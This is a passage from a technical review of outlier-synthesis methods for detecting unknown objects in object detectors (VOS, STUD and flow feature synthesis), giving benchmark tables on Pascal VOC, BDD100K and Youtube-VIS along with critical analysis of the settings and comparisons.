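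The tests of β used the same noisy VOC images as the tests of t and the queue size. At the chosen value of 0.1, AUROC was 83.41%. Reducing β to 0.01 lowered AUROC by less than a point, but raising it to only 0.15 lowered AUROC to 77.47%. Training broke down at 0.5, where mAP on the known classes fell from 48.7% to 36.4% and FPR95 reached 99.33%, so almost every noisy detection was accepted as known. Performance was therefore more sensitive to raising β than to lowering it, at least on VOC. Du and colleagues report no such test on BDD100K.

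The best weight can be very different in other settings. *LS-VOS* (2023) adapts virtual outliers to detectors that work on laser scans. On KITTI, a driving dataset, raising the weight of the outlier loss from 0.1 to 5 cut FPR95 from 30.73% to 20.58%, with little or no loss of accuracy on the known classes. But the calibration error, which measures the mismatch between a detector's confidence and how often it is right, rose from 0.29 to 0.41, apparently because the tighter boundary around the known classes also lowered the detector's confidence in real known objects. A user who needs reliable confidence values might therefore choose a lower weight than one who cares only about FPR95.

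The starting step matters less than β. In another test on the noisy VOC images, AUROC was 78.55% when the loss was switched on at step 2,000 of 18,000, 80.64% at step 8,000 and 83.41% at step 12,000, the setting that Du and colleagues adopted. Starting at step 10,000 gave about the same AUROC as starting at 12,000 and a better FPR95 (49.55%, against 54.69%). Starting at step 16,000, which leaves 2,000 steps with the loss, gave an AUROC of 82.70%. Starting too early did more harm than starting late, which supports their explanation that the features must first separate the classes. According to the copy of the instructions on ecosyste.ms, users should set the starting step and the queue size themselves before training.

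Liu and colleagues' hinge loss also needs a weight, and they too set it to 0.1. Switching to the logistic loss therefore removes two settings and keeps the others.

### What the outliers cannot teach

A virtual outlier enters the detector at the last layer of the classifier. In pytorch-ood, the queues store features as fixed numbers, detached from the layers that produced them. An error on an outlier can therefore adjust the class weights w_k, φ and the weights of the last layer, but not the earlier layers.

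The half of the loss that concerns real objects can also affect the backbone, because the network has just computed these objects' features and the error can propagate back through the second stage. The region proposal network uses the backbone's output, so the uncertainty loss could change the proposals indirectly. But a virtual outlier has no position in an image and no box, so it cannot serve as an example of an object to propose, and the proposal stage still learns only from the labelled boxes. Ilyas and colleagues make the same point, and contrast VOS with Dream-Box, a later method that trains the region proposal network itself on outliers.

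Du and colleagues report that a detector trained with VOS on BDD100K put 25% more boxes on unknown objects than a plain Faster R-CNN did at the same thresholds. They don't explain the increase. The loss may have changed the backbone, or changed the last layer so that more boxes passed the confidence threshold. *LS-VOS* also notes that detectors trained with synthesised outliers tend to predict more objects per scan. Several boxes can fall on the same object, so more boxes don't necessarily mean that the detector found more objects.

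The number of unknown objects that the detector rejected rose by 63%. Whether fewer passed as known depends on how many the plain detector rejected, a figure missing from the paper. If the plain detector drew 100 boxes on unknown objects and rejected 40, VOS would draw 125 and reject 65. The same number, 60, would pass in both cases, though the share passing would fall from 60% to 48%. If the plain detector rejected fewer than 40 in 100, VOS would let more unknown objects through. With the energy score and a threshold that keeps 95% of known objects, a plain detector trained on BDD100K rejects about 40% of detections on MS-COCO images and 45% on OpenImages, so the number that pass may hardly have changed.

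## First results on Pascal VOC and BDD100K (2022)

Du and colleagues tested VOS on detectors trained on either Pascal VOC or BDD100K. They ran the detectors on photographs that contain no known objects, taken from MS-COCO and OpenImages, two large collections of everyday pictures. They then measured how many of the resulting boxes were accepted as known.

### The benchmark

| | Pascal VOC | BDD100K |
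|---|---|---|
| Known classes | 20 | 10 |
| Training images | 16,551 | 69,853 |
| Validation images with known objects | 4,952 | 10,000 |
| MS-COCO images without known objects | 930 | 1,880 |
| OpenImages images without known objects | 1,761 | 1,761 |

Du and colleagues checked the test photographs by hand to make sure none showed a known class. Any class the detector assigns to an object in them should therefore be wrong, so nobody has to outline or label the unknown objects. The known objects used for comparison are detections on the validation images.

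The class list determines which photographs qualify as unknowns. A picture of a cow can serve as an unknown for BDD100K but not for VOC, which has a cow class. VOC's classes also include chairs, bottles and dogs, which appear in many photographs. This is probably why half as many MS-COCO pictures qualified for VOC as for BDD100K.

VOC consists of everyday photographs much like the test images, so a detector trained on it has to detect that the object itself is unfamiliar. BDD100K consists of street scenes filmed from a car. A photograph of a cow in a field differs from these in its whole setting, so a detector trained on BDD100K can do well partly by responding to the scene, and researchers have since criticised the benchmark.

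### Main results

Du and colleagues compared VOS with eight other methods, all using the same ResNet-50 backbone and no real outlier images. Five of these only compute a score from the plain detector, so they share its mAP. Four are the largest softmax probability, ODIN, the Mahalanobis distance and the energy score. The fifth uses Gram matrices, which record how the features within a layer vary together, to look for patterns absent from training.

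The remaining three methods change how the detector is trained. Generalized ODIN replaces the classification layer with one that splits each logit into two learned parts. CSI trains the detector to recognise how far an object has been rotated and to keep the features of different objects apart. The GAN method trains the detector to be uncertain about generated images.

All figures are percentages, and those after ± are standard deviations over three runs. The rows run from the highest FPR95 on MS-COCO to the lowest, with VOS at the end. These are the results for detectors trained on VOC:

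| Method | FPR95, MS-COCO | AUROC, MS-COCO | FPR95, OpenImages | AUROC, OpenImages | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 96.46 | 59.25 | 96.27 | 57.42 | 48.7 |
| Softmax probability | 70.99 | 83.45 | 73.13 | 81.91 | 48.7 |
| Gram matrices | 62.75 | 79.88 | 67.42 | 77.62 | 48.7 |
| GAN images | 60.93 | 83.67 | 59.97 | 82.67 | 48.5 |
| CSI | 59.91 | 81.83 | 57.41 | 82.95 | 48.1 |
| ODIN | 59.82 | 82.20 | 63.14 | 82.59 | 48.7 |
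| Generalized ODIN | 59.57 | 83.12 | 70.28 | 79.23 | 48.1 |
| Energy score | 56.89 | 83.69 | 58.69 | 82.98 | 48.7 |
| VOS, ResNet-50 | 47.53 ± 2.9 | 88.70 ± 1.2 | 51.33 ± 1.6 | 85.23 ± 0.6 | 48.9 ± 0.2 |
| VOS, RegNet | 47.77 ± 1.1 | 89.00 ± 0.4 | 48.33 ± 1.6 | 87.59 ± 0.2 | 51.6 ± 0.1 |

And these are the results for BDD100K:

| Method | FPR95, MS-COCO | AUROC, MS-COCO | FPR95, OpenImages | AUROC, OpenImages | mAP |
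|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 80.94 | 75.87 | 79.04 | 77.38 | 31.2 |
| ODIN | 62.85 | 74.44 | 58.92 | 76.61 | 31.2 |
| Gram matrices | 60.93 | 74.93 | 77.55 | 59.38 | 31.2 |
| Energy score | 60.06 | 77.48 | 54.97 | 79.60 | 31.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 57.66 | 84.92 | 60.16 | 86.88 | 31.2 |
| Generalized ODIN | 57.27 | 85.22 | 50.17 | 87.18 | 31.8 |
| GAN images | 57.03 | 78.82 | 50.61 | 81.25 | 31.4 |
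| CSI | 47.10 | 84.09 | 37.06 | 87.99 | 30.6 |
| VOS, ResNet-50 | 44.27 ± 2.0 | 86.87 ± 2.1 | 35.54 ± 1.7 | 88.52 ± 1.3 | 31.3 ± 0.0 |
| VOS, RegNet | 36.61 ± 0.9 | 89.08 ± 0.6 | 27.24 ± 1.3 | 92.13 ± 0.5 | 32.5 ± 0.1 |

Among the ResNet-50 detectors, VOS has the best FPR95 and AUROC on every combination of training and test data. It also keeps the plain detector's accuracy on the known classes, whereas CSI loses 0.6 points of mAP on both datasets. But VOS still classifies between 36% and 51% of the detections on unknown objects as known, even at a threshold that rejects 5% of known detections.

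### The 9.36-point headline

The paper's abstract reports that VOS cuts FPR95 "by up to 9.36%" compared with the previous best method, and Du repeats the figure in his thesis. This is the drop in percentage points from 56.89% for the energy score to 47.53% for VOS, when the detector is trained on VOC and tested on MS-COCO. With OpenImages as the test set, VOS leads the next-best method, CSI, by 6.1 points on VOC. On BDD100K, it leads CSI by 2.8 points with MS-COCO and 1.5 with OpenImages.

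The leads on BDD100K are small enough to be due to chance. Du and colleagues give no standard deviations for the other methods, which suggests they ran each one only once. If CSI varies between runs as much as VOS does, the difference between a three-run average and a single run has a standard deviation of √(2.0²/3 + 2.0²), or about 2.3 points, with MS-COCO, and about 2.0 points with OpenImages. The leads are of similar size, at 2.8 and 1.5 points respectively. The same calculation gives a standard deviation of 3.3 points for the headline comparison, so a lead of 9.36 points is unlikely to be due to chance, although three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation.

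Some of the paper's smaller comparisons list slightly worse MS-COCO results for the full method, with an FPR95 of 49.02% on VOC and 46.08% on BDD100K. These results probably predate May 2022, when the two-layer uncertainty head replaced logistic regression, because the matching VOC AUROC, 88.66%, also appears in a test of the logistic-regression head. With these results, the headline reduction in FPR95 would have been 7.87 points and the lead over CSI on BDD100K about one point.

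Compared with the energy score alone, however, VOS improved results more on BDD100K than on VOC. On BDD100K it lowered FPR95 by 15.8 points when the unknown objects came from MS-COCO and by 19.4 when they came from OpenImages, against 9.4 and 7.4 on VOC. This comparison is a better measure of what the extra training adds, because VOS also scores objects by their energy. The training clearly helps on driving data, but CSI's training helps nearly as much.

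The lowest FPR95 figures for BDD100K, 36.61% and 27.24%, come from a detector with a different backbone, RegNetX-4.0GF. Du and colleagues ran none of the other methods on it, so a fair comparison has to use the ResNet-50 rows. Changing the backbone lowered the FPR95 of VOS by 7.7 and 8.3 points, several times its lead over CSI. The new backbone also raised mAP, so its features are probably better, and CSI or the energy score might have gained as much from them. On VOC with MS-COCO, the change made almost no difference to FPR95.

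### Why Mahalanobis scoring works on one dataset only

The Mahalanobis score uses the same kind of model as VOS, one Gaussian per class with a shared covariance, but it hardly works on VOC. With MS-COCO as the source of unknown objects, its AUROC is 59.25%. Its FPR95 of 96.46% is no better than chance, since a random score that keeps 95% of known objects also keeps about 95% of unknown ones.

On BDD100K the same score has an AUROC of 84.92% with MS-COCO, against 86.87% for VOS. This gap is smaller than the standard deviation of VOS, but the score's FPR95 is 13 points higher. The two measures can disagree because FPR95 depends on the least familiar known objects. If more than 5% of the known objects lie far from their class means, the threshold must be loosened to accept some of them, and many unknown objects are then accepted too. AUROC is less affected because it averages over all pairs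 of known and unknown objects.

Du and colleagues do not discuss why the score does so much better on BDD100K, so any explanation is conjecture. The difference in scenes seems to me the most plausible one, because a Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in all 1,024 directions of the feature space. If the features are independent and normal, and the lighting, sharpness and viewpoint of an everyday photograph shift them by 0.3 standard deviations in each direction relative to street scenes, the squared distance rises by 1,024 × 0.09, or about 92. This is twice its usual standard deviation of 45 and would alone give an AUROC of about 92%. A single logit depends on one direction, so it would typically shift by only 0.3 standard deviations, for an AUROC of about 58%.

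This would fit the way the two scores change between the datasets, since VOC has no such difference in scenes. With MS-COCO as the test set, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score is 26 points higher on BDD100K than on VOC, while that of the energy score is 6 points lower.

The classes may also matter. In VOC, a shared covariance has to describe people, bottles, sofas and sheep photographed from all sides, while the road users in BDD100K, seen from a car, probably vary less. Known objects from a widely spread class would then look unfamiliar more often on VOC.

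The score also depends heavily on the dataset in image classification. In *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, Regmi reports AUROCs from 59.40% on celebrity portraits to 89.75% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. He also tested a relative version, which subtracts the object's distance from a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together and so discounts deviations unrelated to class. This raised AUROC from 70.45% to 88.25% on a benchmark where the unknown objects are unfamiliar car models. The known and unknown pictures in that benchmark differ in little besides the car model, and VOC may be a milder case of the same problem. If the scene explains the good result on BDD100K, the relative version should lose some of its advantage there, but Du and colleagues did not test it.

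The failure on VOC is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation of VOS. If unknown objects lay in the low-likelihood regions of the class Gaussians, their distance from the class means should distinguish them from known objects. On VOC it barely does, yet VOS has its largest lead there, with outliers drawn from Gaussians of the same form. Training with VOS may change the features enough to make the Gaussians more useful, or the outliers may help for some other reason.

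### Comparing sources of outliers

Du and colleagues tested how much the source of the outliers matters by training ResNet-50 detectors on VOC with several kinds of outliers and evaluating them on MS-COCO. The first row below, from the main results, shows the energy score without outliers.

| Source of outliers | AUROC (%) | mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (energy score) | 83.69 | 48.7 |
| GAN images | 83.67 | 48.5 |
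| Blended images of known objects, ratio setting 0.4 | 61.23 | 44.3 |
| Blended images of known objects, ratio setting 1 | 63.99 | 46.9 |
| Known object features plus Gaussian noise | 68.02 | 48.7 |
| Known object features plus trained noise | 66.67 | 48.6 |
| Plain Gaussian noise | 85.98 | 48.5 |
| All negative proposals | 63.45 | 48.1 |
| Random negative proposals | 66.03 | 48.5 |
| Negative proposals with high background probability | 77.26 | 48.5 |
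| VOS | 88.66 | 48.6 |
| Real images from OpenImages | 90.18 | not reported |

Training with outliers from most of these sources gave worse results than training without outliers, and the worst sources produce outliers close to known objects. Adding noise to the feature of a car leaves it near that car, so the detector has to learn opposite answers for nearly the same point. Blending has a similar problem. With the ratio setting at 0.4, most blends consist largely of one of the two objects, while a setting of 1 makes all ratios equally likely. The detector accordingly did worse at 0.4 and lost more than four points of mAP. Among the negative proposals, those with a high background probability probably contain the fewest pieces of known objects, and they did the least harm.

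Using plain Gaussian noise, which is unrelated to any class, as outliers raised AUROC by 2.3 points over the energy score, while VOS raised it by 5.0. Nearly half of the gain therefore requires no fitting to the known classes, and the fitted Gaussians account for the other 2.7 points. That contribution could be a good deal smaller or larger, because the standard deviation for VOS is 1.2 points and Du and colleagues give none for the noise. They argue, plausibly, that noise outliers are too simple to shape the boundary as well as VOS does.

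Training on ordinary samples from the class Gaussians, instead of the least likely ones, would have shown whether selecting for low likelihood matters. Repeating the noise test on BDD100K would have shown whether fitting the Gaussians helps more on driving data, where the queues are shorter and the estimates less accurate.

For real outliers, Du and colleagues used outlier exposure with OpenImages pictures, after removing any that overlapped with the VOC classes. This scored 1.5 points higher than VOS. Real images may have had an advantage because OpenImages and MS-COCO are both broad collections of everyday photographs, so the detector could have trained on some of the kinds of object later used as unknowns in the test. VOS came close without any outside data, which is good evidence for it on VOC, though Du and colleagues report only the AUROC.

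The rows for noise, negative proposals and VOS are the easiest to compare, since only the outliers seem to differ between them. The other rows are harder to compare. Du and colleagues write that all the variants share one loss, but also that they trained the detector towards a uniform prediction on GAN and blended images. Outlier exposure has its own loss too.

### Counting boxes

On BDD100K, VOS drew 25% more boxes on unknown objects than the plain detector and rejected 63% more. We can use the 25% to convert the percentages in the main results into rough counts. For every 100 boxes that the plain detector draws on MS-COCO images, 60 pass as known under the energy score. VOS would draw 125, of which about 55 (44.27%) would pass. On OpenImages, the counts are 55 for the plain detector and 44 for VOS. The number of unknown objects that pass would thus fall by 8% on MS-COCO and 19% on OpenImages,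 while FPR95 falls by 26% and 35% in relative terms.

Even this may be too favourable. The calculation implies at least 74% more rejections, so the reported 63% must come from a different threshold or mix of images. The extra boxes are not necessarily a fault, since a box marked "unknown" might be more useful to a car's planning software than no box.

### Image classifiers

Du and colleagues also applied VOS to classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, treating the whole image as the box. Averaged over six sets of unfamiliar images, VOS had an FPR95 of 24.87% with one network design and 22.47% with another, compared with 27.33% and 23.13% for the best competing methods. With the first design, classification accuracy was 94.68%, and 94.84% without VOS. The gains are smaller than on VOC, but they show that the method does not depend on features specific to detectors. In Regmi's later comparison of image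 classifiers, however, VOS did worse than the plain softmax probability on the unfamiliar car models, with an FPR95 of 63.16% against 58.17%.

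## Unknown objects taken from video frames (2022)

In the same year as VOS, Du and colleagues published STUD (spatial-temporal unknown distillation), which takes its outliers from video instead of a fitted Gaussian. A camera on a moving car records billboards, traffic cones, street lights and overbridges, which nobody labels because the detector only has to find road users. STUD mixes the features of such objects into artificial unknowns and trains the detector to tell these from the known classes. It needs video only for training, and at test time the detector processes single images, as with VOS.

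### From video to outlier

Each training step starts from a key frame, which contains known objects such as cars. The program picks three reference frames at random from the nine frames on either side. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a tracking set labelled at five frames a second. If STUD counts these labelled frames, nine frames span 1.8 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 25 metres.

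The detector proposes boxes in each reference frame. The program ranks each frame's proposals by energy and keeps those between the 40th and 60th percentiles. Proposals with lower energy may be known objects, and those with higher energy may be plain background that is too easy to tell apart from known objects. With 100 proposals per frame, 20 would remain in each, or 60 across three frames.

The program then compares each candidate j with a known object i in the key frame. A small network of two convolutional layers and an averaging step encodes both features, and the dissimilarity is the squared distance between the encoded features ĥ:

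s_ij = ‖ĥ_i − ĥ_j‖²

A softmax turns the dissimilarities into weights, and the outlier is the weighted average of the candidates' original features:

α_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

o_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j

This gives each known object its own outlier. The detector trains on both with nearly the same logistic energy loss as VOS, but it multiplies the energy by one learned weight instead of passing it through a small network.

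Suppose each feature vector had two numbers, the encoder left them unchanged, and the known object were a car at (3, 1). Three candidates might be weighted as follows.

| Candidate | Feature | Squared distance from the car | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hidden van | (3, 2) | 1 | 2.7 | 0.04 |
| Street light | (2, 2) | 2 | 7.4 | 0.11 |
| Billboard | (1, 1) | 4 | 54.6 | 0.84 |

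The outlier is at about (1.20, 1.16), close to the billboard but pulled slightly towards the car.

The weights depend heavily on the scale of the features. If every number in the example were doubled, the squared distances would be 4, 8 and 16, and the billboard, the most dissimilar candidate, would get 99.97% of the weight. The average would then be nearly identical to the billboard's features. Du and colleagues don't say how they train the encoder or control its scale, so it's unclear how many objects usually contribute to the average.

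A large distance from one known object also doesn't make a candidate unknown. A pedestrian looks very different from a car, so a pedestrian among the candidates could get most of the weight, and the detector would learn to treat pedestrians as unfamiliar. Only the energy filter could exclude such a pedestrian, but one that is distant or partly hidden may well have a middling energy and pass.

Another drawback is that the filter discards unknown objects that the detector confidently mistakes for known ones, such as a stray dog classified as a pedestrian, because their energy is low. The method therefore tends to miss the unknown objects that the detector most needs to learn about. It also can't use unlabelled objects that the proposal network has learned to ignore.

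### What an average of several objects represents

A mixture of a billboard and a street light does not correspond to any object in the video. The encoder's convolutions need a grid as input, which suggests that the program averages the small feature patches cut out for each box rather than the final 1,024-number vectors. The top of the billboard would then be blended with the top of the street light, as in a double exposure.

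Averaging also makes features more alike. If three unrelated objects each lie 32 units from their common mean in a high-dimensional space, their equal-weight average lies about 18 units from it (32/√3). An average may have fewer zeros than any real object. If each value is zero for 80% of objects, independently, it is zero in about 51% of three-object averages. The detector could learn to recognise these signs of averaging without learning much about unfamiliar objects, just as it might learn to recognise Gaussian samples in VOS.

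Mixtures might still be useful because they could soften the effect of a known object that slips through the filter, provided that no single candidate takes nearly all the weight. If the averaging took place just before the last layer, the mixture's logits would be the same weighted average of the candidates' logits, and its energy could never be lower than the weighted average of theirs. For example, with two known classes, candidates with logits (4, 0) and (0, 4) each have an energy of about −4.0. Their equal mixture has logits (2, 2) and an energy of about −2.7, so it resembles the known classes less than either candidate does.

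### Results on driving video

Du and colleagues trained on BDD100K video and took their unknown objects from MS-COCO and the driving dataset nuImages. They removed test images that overlapped with the known classes. All methods below use a ResNet-50 backbone, and all figures except the hours are percentages.

| Method | FPR95, MS-COCO | AUROC, MS-COCO | FPR95, nuImages | AUROC, nuImages | mAP | Training hours |
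|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 90.11 | 66.32 | 93.98 | 59.21 | 31.0 | 9.1 |
| ODIN | 80.32 | 68.49 | 87.75 | 66.51 | 31.0 | 9.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 63.06 | 79.95 | 79.02 | 68.94 | 31.0 | 9.1 |
| Gram matrices | 68.78 | 66.13 | 82.60 | 71.56 | 31.0 | 9.1 |
| Energy score | 78.36 | 73.75 | 86.02 | 67.08 | 31.0 | 9.1 |
| Generalized ODIN | 75.99 | 78.63 | 92.15 | 67.23 | 30.9 | 10.5 |
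| CSI | 69.38 | 80.85 | 80.06 | 72.59 | 29.8 | 15.3 |
| GAN images | 67.95 | 78.33 | 88.53 | 66.50 | 30.1 | 14.6 |
| STUD | 52.18 ± 2.2 | 85.67 ± 0.6 | 77.57 ± 3.0 | 75.67 ± 0.7 | 30.5 ± 0.2 | 10.1 |

On MS-COCO, STUD's FPR95 is 10.88 points lower than that of the Mahalanobis score, the next-best method, a gap far larger than the variation between runs. On nuImages, its lead is only 1.45 points, less than half a standard deviation, and more than three-quarters of the detections are still classified as known. Its lead there is clearer in AUROC, at 3.1 points over CSI.

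Compared with the energy score, STUD also lowers FPR95 by more on MS-COCO (26.2 points) than on nuImages (8.5 points). The nuImages result is more relevant for a method meant to make cars safer, because cars encounter unknown objects on roads.

The extra training adds one hour to the plain detector's training time on four graphics cards, whereas CSI and the GAN method add five or six. *Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection* (2023) later claimed that its method trains even faster because it needs fewer artificial samples.

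STUD's lead on MS-COCO also depends on the backbone. With RegNetX-4.0GF, its FPR95 stayed almost the same, at 52.51%, while CSI's fell from 69.38% to 52.98% and the Mahalanobis score's fell from 63.06% to 54.02%. This cut STUD's lead from almost 11 points to half a point. On nuImages, Gram matrices had a much lower FPR95 than STUD, 63.61% against 79.75%, but their AUROC was nine points lower. The best BDD100K figures for VOS also came from RegNetX-4.0GF, so competing methods might have caught up there too.

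### Results on Youtube-VIS

The second training set, Youtube-VIS, consists of everyday videos with 40 labelled classes, including people, trucks, giant pandas and surfboards. Du and colleagues trained on 2,388 videos and held out 597 for evaluation. CSI was the strongest competing method.

| Method | FPR95, MS-COCO | AUROC, MS-COCO | FPR95, nuImages | AUROC, nuImages | mAP | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
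| Energy score | 91.77 | 70.58 | 91.78 | 59.05 | 24.8 | 9.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 85.60 | 72.16 | 95.65 | 62.02 | 24.8 | 9.2 |
| CSI | 80.21 | 73.89 | 84.85 | 68.84 | 23.3 | 15.7 |
| STUD | 79.82 ± 0.2 | 75.55 ± 0.3 | 76.93 ± 0.4 | 71.48 ± 0.6 | 24.5 ± 0.3 | 10.2 |

The pattern is reversed for the detector trained on everyday videos. STUD's FPR95 is 7.9 points lower than CSI's on nuImages but only 0.4 points lower on MS-COCO. With either training set, STUD's lead is larger on the test images that look less like the training videos (everyday photographs for the driving detector, street scenes for the everyday one). This would be expected if part of the gain came from recognising an unfamiliar scene.

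### Do the outliers need to come from video?

Du and colleagues replaced the source of the outliers in the BDD100K experiment. The first row, from the main results, shows the energy score without outliers.

| Source of outliers | AUROC, MS-COCO (%) | AUROC, nuImages (%) | mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (energy score) | 73.75 | 67.08 | 31.0 |
| Most dissimilar object in a reference frame | 83.04 | 71.38 | 30.2 |
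| Random object | 79.61 | 70.42 | 30.3 |
| Object with middling energy | 83.60 | 71.24 | 30.3 |
| Negative proposal | 80.94 | 72.92 | 30.0 |
| GAN images | 78.33 | 66.50 | 30.1 |
| Blended images of known objects | 81.76 | 70.17 | 27.6 |
| Known object features plus Gaussian noise | 83.64 | 71.50 | 30.3 |
| STUD | 85.67 | 75.67 | 30.5 |

Adding noise to the features of known objects, which needs no video, gives 9.9 of STUD's 11.9-point gain on MS-COCO but only 4.4 of its 8.6-point gain on nuImages. Real roadside objects therefore seem to help most when the unknown objects also come from street scenes, which supports the idea behind STUD.

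The success of noise is surprising, because Du and colleagues found in the VOS paper that adding noise to known features made detection worse on Pascal VOC. The datasets differ, and the amount of noise may too, so the ranking of outlier sources on one dataset is a poor guide to the ranking on another.

The benefit of averaging is less clear. With one reference frame instead of three, STUD's AUROC on MS-COCO fell by 5.24 points to about 80.4%, which is worse than the 83.60% from a single object of middling energy with no averaging. Averaging within one frame may therefore do harm, and the gain seems to depend on using several frames. Du and colleagues attribute the gain to the greater variety of objects, but frames less than two seconds away often show the same objects, such as a billboard. Drawing the frames from the whole video, which should give more variety, lowered AUROC from 85.67% to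 80.35%. They attribute this drop to distant frames showing more dissimilar scenes and so supplying unknowns that are too easy. Using more than three frames also made the results worse, perhaps because many of the added features are redundant.

The best range may differ for Youtube-VIS, whose training videos have about 28 frames each. A window of nine frames on either side covers most of a Youtube-VIS video but only about a tenth of a BDD100K video. Du and colleagues used the same range for both datasets and tested other ranges only on BDD100K.

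### Sensitivity to the settings

The energy filter makes a large difference to FPR95:

| Proposals kept, by energy percentile | FPR95, MS-COCO (%) | FPR95, nuImages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62.23 | 83.54 |
| 0–20 | 61.41 | 82.33 |
| 20–40 | 57.73 | 82.13 |
| 40–60 | 52.18 | 77.57 |
| 60–80 | 62.29 | 85.12 |
| 80–100 | 65.86 | 88.47 |

The weight β of the uncertainty loss matters about as much:

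| β | FPR95, MS-COCO (%) | FPR95, nuImages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 63.52 | 86.18 |
| 0.04 | 59.52 | 84.01 |
| 0.05 | 52.18 | 77.57 |
| 0.06 | 57.37 | 85.53 |
| 0.07 | 55.03 | 84.43 |

Raising β from 0.05 to 0.06 increases FPR95 by 5 points on MS-COCO and by 8 on nuImages. At every value of β except 0.05, STUD does worse on nuImages than the Mahalanobis score, CSI and Gram matrices. It also does worse than these three methods with every energy band other than the chosen one, except that two bands narrowly beat Gram matrices.

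These tests use the same MS-COCO and nuImages pictures as the main results, and Du and colleagues mention no separate images for tuning. For VOS, they described tuning on noisy VOC images. If they chose STUD's settings from these tables, the main results are too favourable, because a user without examples of the unknown objects can't pick the best β for them. The competing methods may not have had the same tuning. For example, ODIN kept the temperature from its original paper.

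This matters a lot for the claim to beat every other method on nuImages, but little for the comparison with the energy score on MS-COCO, since even the worst setting in the two tables improves on that score by more than 12 points. AUROC on MS-COCO is also steadier, staying between 83.49% and 85.67% for all five values of β.

The choice of loss had an even larger effect.

| Loss | FPR95, MS-COCO | FPR95, nuImages | AUROC, MS-COCO | AUROC, nuImages | mAP |
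|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, without the learned weight | 64.06 | 85.31 | 83.15 | 69.67 | 30.1 |
| Squared hinge | 74.73 | 90.70 | 74.32 | 62.59 | 30.2 |
| Extra class for outliers | 84.34 | 93.63 | 59.40 | 56.25 | 30.8 |
| Full STUD | 52.18 | 77.57 | 85.67 | 75.67 | 30.5 |

With the hinge loss, the outliers barely improve on the energy score's AUROC of 73.75% on MS-COCO. Training them as an extra class works much worse than using no outliers. This may be because Faster R-CNN already has an output for background. Its usual training treats an unlabelled billboard as background, while the extra class would require a different label for a mixture containing the same billboard. The same change lowered the AUROC of VOS on BDD100K by only about a point, and its Gaussian samples don't conflict with the background output in this way.

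### Why these figures can't be compared with those for VOS

On BDD100K with MS-COCO as the test set, VOS has an FPR95 of 44.27% and STUD has an FPR95 of 52.18%, both with ResNet-50. These figures don't show that VOS is better, because the two experiments have little in common beyond the dataset names.

| | VOS experiment | STUD experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 69,853 | 273,406 |
| Known classes | 10 | 8 |
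| Validation images with known objects | 10,000 | 39,973 |
| MS-COCO test images | 1,880 | 1,914 |
| Training steps | 90,000 | 52,500 |
| FPR95 of the energy score, MS-COCO (%) | 60.06 | 78.36 |
| FPR95 of the Mahalanobis score, MS-COCO (%) | 57.66 | 63.06 |
| FPR95 of CSI, MS-COCO (%) | 47.10 | 69.38 |

STUD had four times as many training images as VOS, but they probably show far fewer places. Yu and colleagues labelled one frame from each video for ordinary detection, so the images used for VOS come from about 70,000 videos. Their tracking set has 1,400 training videos with about 200 labelled frames each. The total, about 280,000 frames, closely matches STUD's image count, so STUD's images probably come from this set, which has about a fiftieth as many videos.

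The eight classes for STUD leave out traffic lights and traffic signs. The detector trained with VOS should accept a traffic light as known, but for STUD a traffic light is an unknown object and may end up in the training outliers.

These differences strongly affect the results of methods tested in both papers. CSI's FPR95, for example, is 22 points higher in the STUD experiment, which is more than the gap between VOS and STUD. Each method improves on the energy score in its own experiment, STUD by 26.2 points of FPR95 and VOS by 15.8, but STUD started from a much worse baseline. Du and colleagues cite VOS in the STUD paper and use its loss, but they did not run VOS on the video data.

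## Learned models of the feature space in place of the Gaussian (2022–2025)

STUD avoided the Gaussian by taking its outliers from real scenes. Other researchers kept generating outliers but replaced the Gaussian with a more flexible model of the features. A Gaussian fits poorly when features are often zero or form several clumps. In 2023, Kumar and colleagues made this replacement for object detectors in *Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection*. Their method, flow feature synthesis (FFS), samples outliers from a neural network that models the features of all known classes together.

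### How a normalizing flow works

A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network. It turns an object feature l into a latent vector z = f(l) with equally many numbers, and its inverse turns z back into l. Training adjusts f until the latent vectors of known objects resemble draws from a standard normal distribution, in which all numbers are independent with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of any feature:

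p(l) = p_Z(f(l)) × |det J|

Here p_Z is the standard normal density and J is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at l. The absolute value of the determinant of J measures how much f stretches the space around l. If f stretches a small region of features over a large latent region, the features there are densely packed, so p(l) is high.

Suppose a feature l is a single positive number and f is the natural logarithm, whose derivative is 1/l. The latent values −1 and 1 both have a standard normal density of 0.24. They correspond to features of 0.37 and 2.72, whose densities are 0.24/0.37 = 0.66 and 0.24/2.72 = 0.09. Unlike a Gaussian, the flow's distribution is lopsided and never gives a negative value.

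Training fits the flow by minimising the average of −log p(l) over known objects. Apart from a constant, −log p(l) equals ½‖f(l)‖² − log|det J|. The squared length pulls the latent vectors towards zero, and the determinant term stops the flow from squeezing all features into one point.

The determinant of a large matrix is slow to compute, so flows use layers that make it fast. A coupling layer splits the vector into halves a and b, keeps a, and replaces b with b × exp(s(a)) + t(a), where s and t are small neural networks. Subtracting t(a) and dividing by exp(s(a)) recovers b, and the logarithm of the determinant is the sum of the numbers in s(a). Kumar and colleagues use a flow design called Glow with two coupling layers.

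### From the flow to an outlier

The flow and the detector train together. At first, the flow only fits the features of labelled objects. After a fixed number of steps, each training step also does the following:

1. The program draws latent vectors, for example 200, from the standard normal distribution.
2. The inverse flow turns them into artificial object features.
3. The program computes the likelihood of each feature with the change-of-variables formula and keeps the least likely one as an outlier.
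4. The classifier computes logits for the outlier and the real objects, and the detector learns to separate their energies with the same kind of logistic loss as in VOS.

VOS needs many more draws, since it takes 10,000 for each class. The full FFS loss is

L_det + 0.0001 × L_nll + 0.1 × L_reg

where L_det is the detector's usual loss, L_nll is the flow's average −log p(l), and L_reg is the energy loss.

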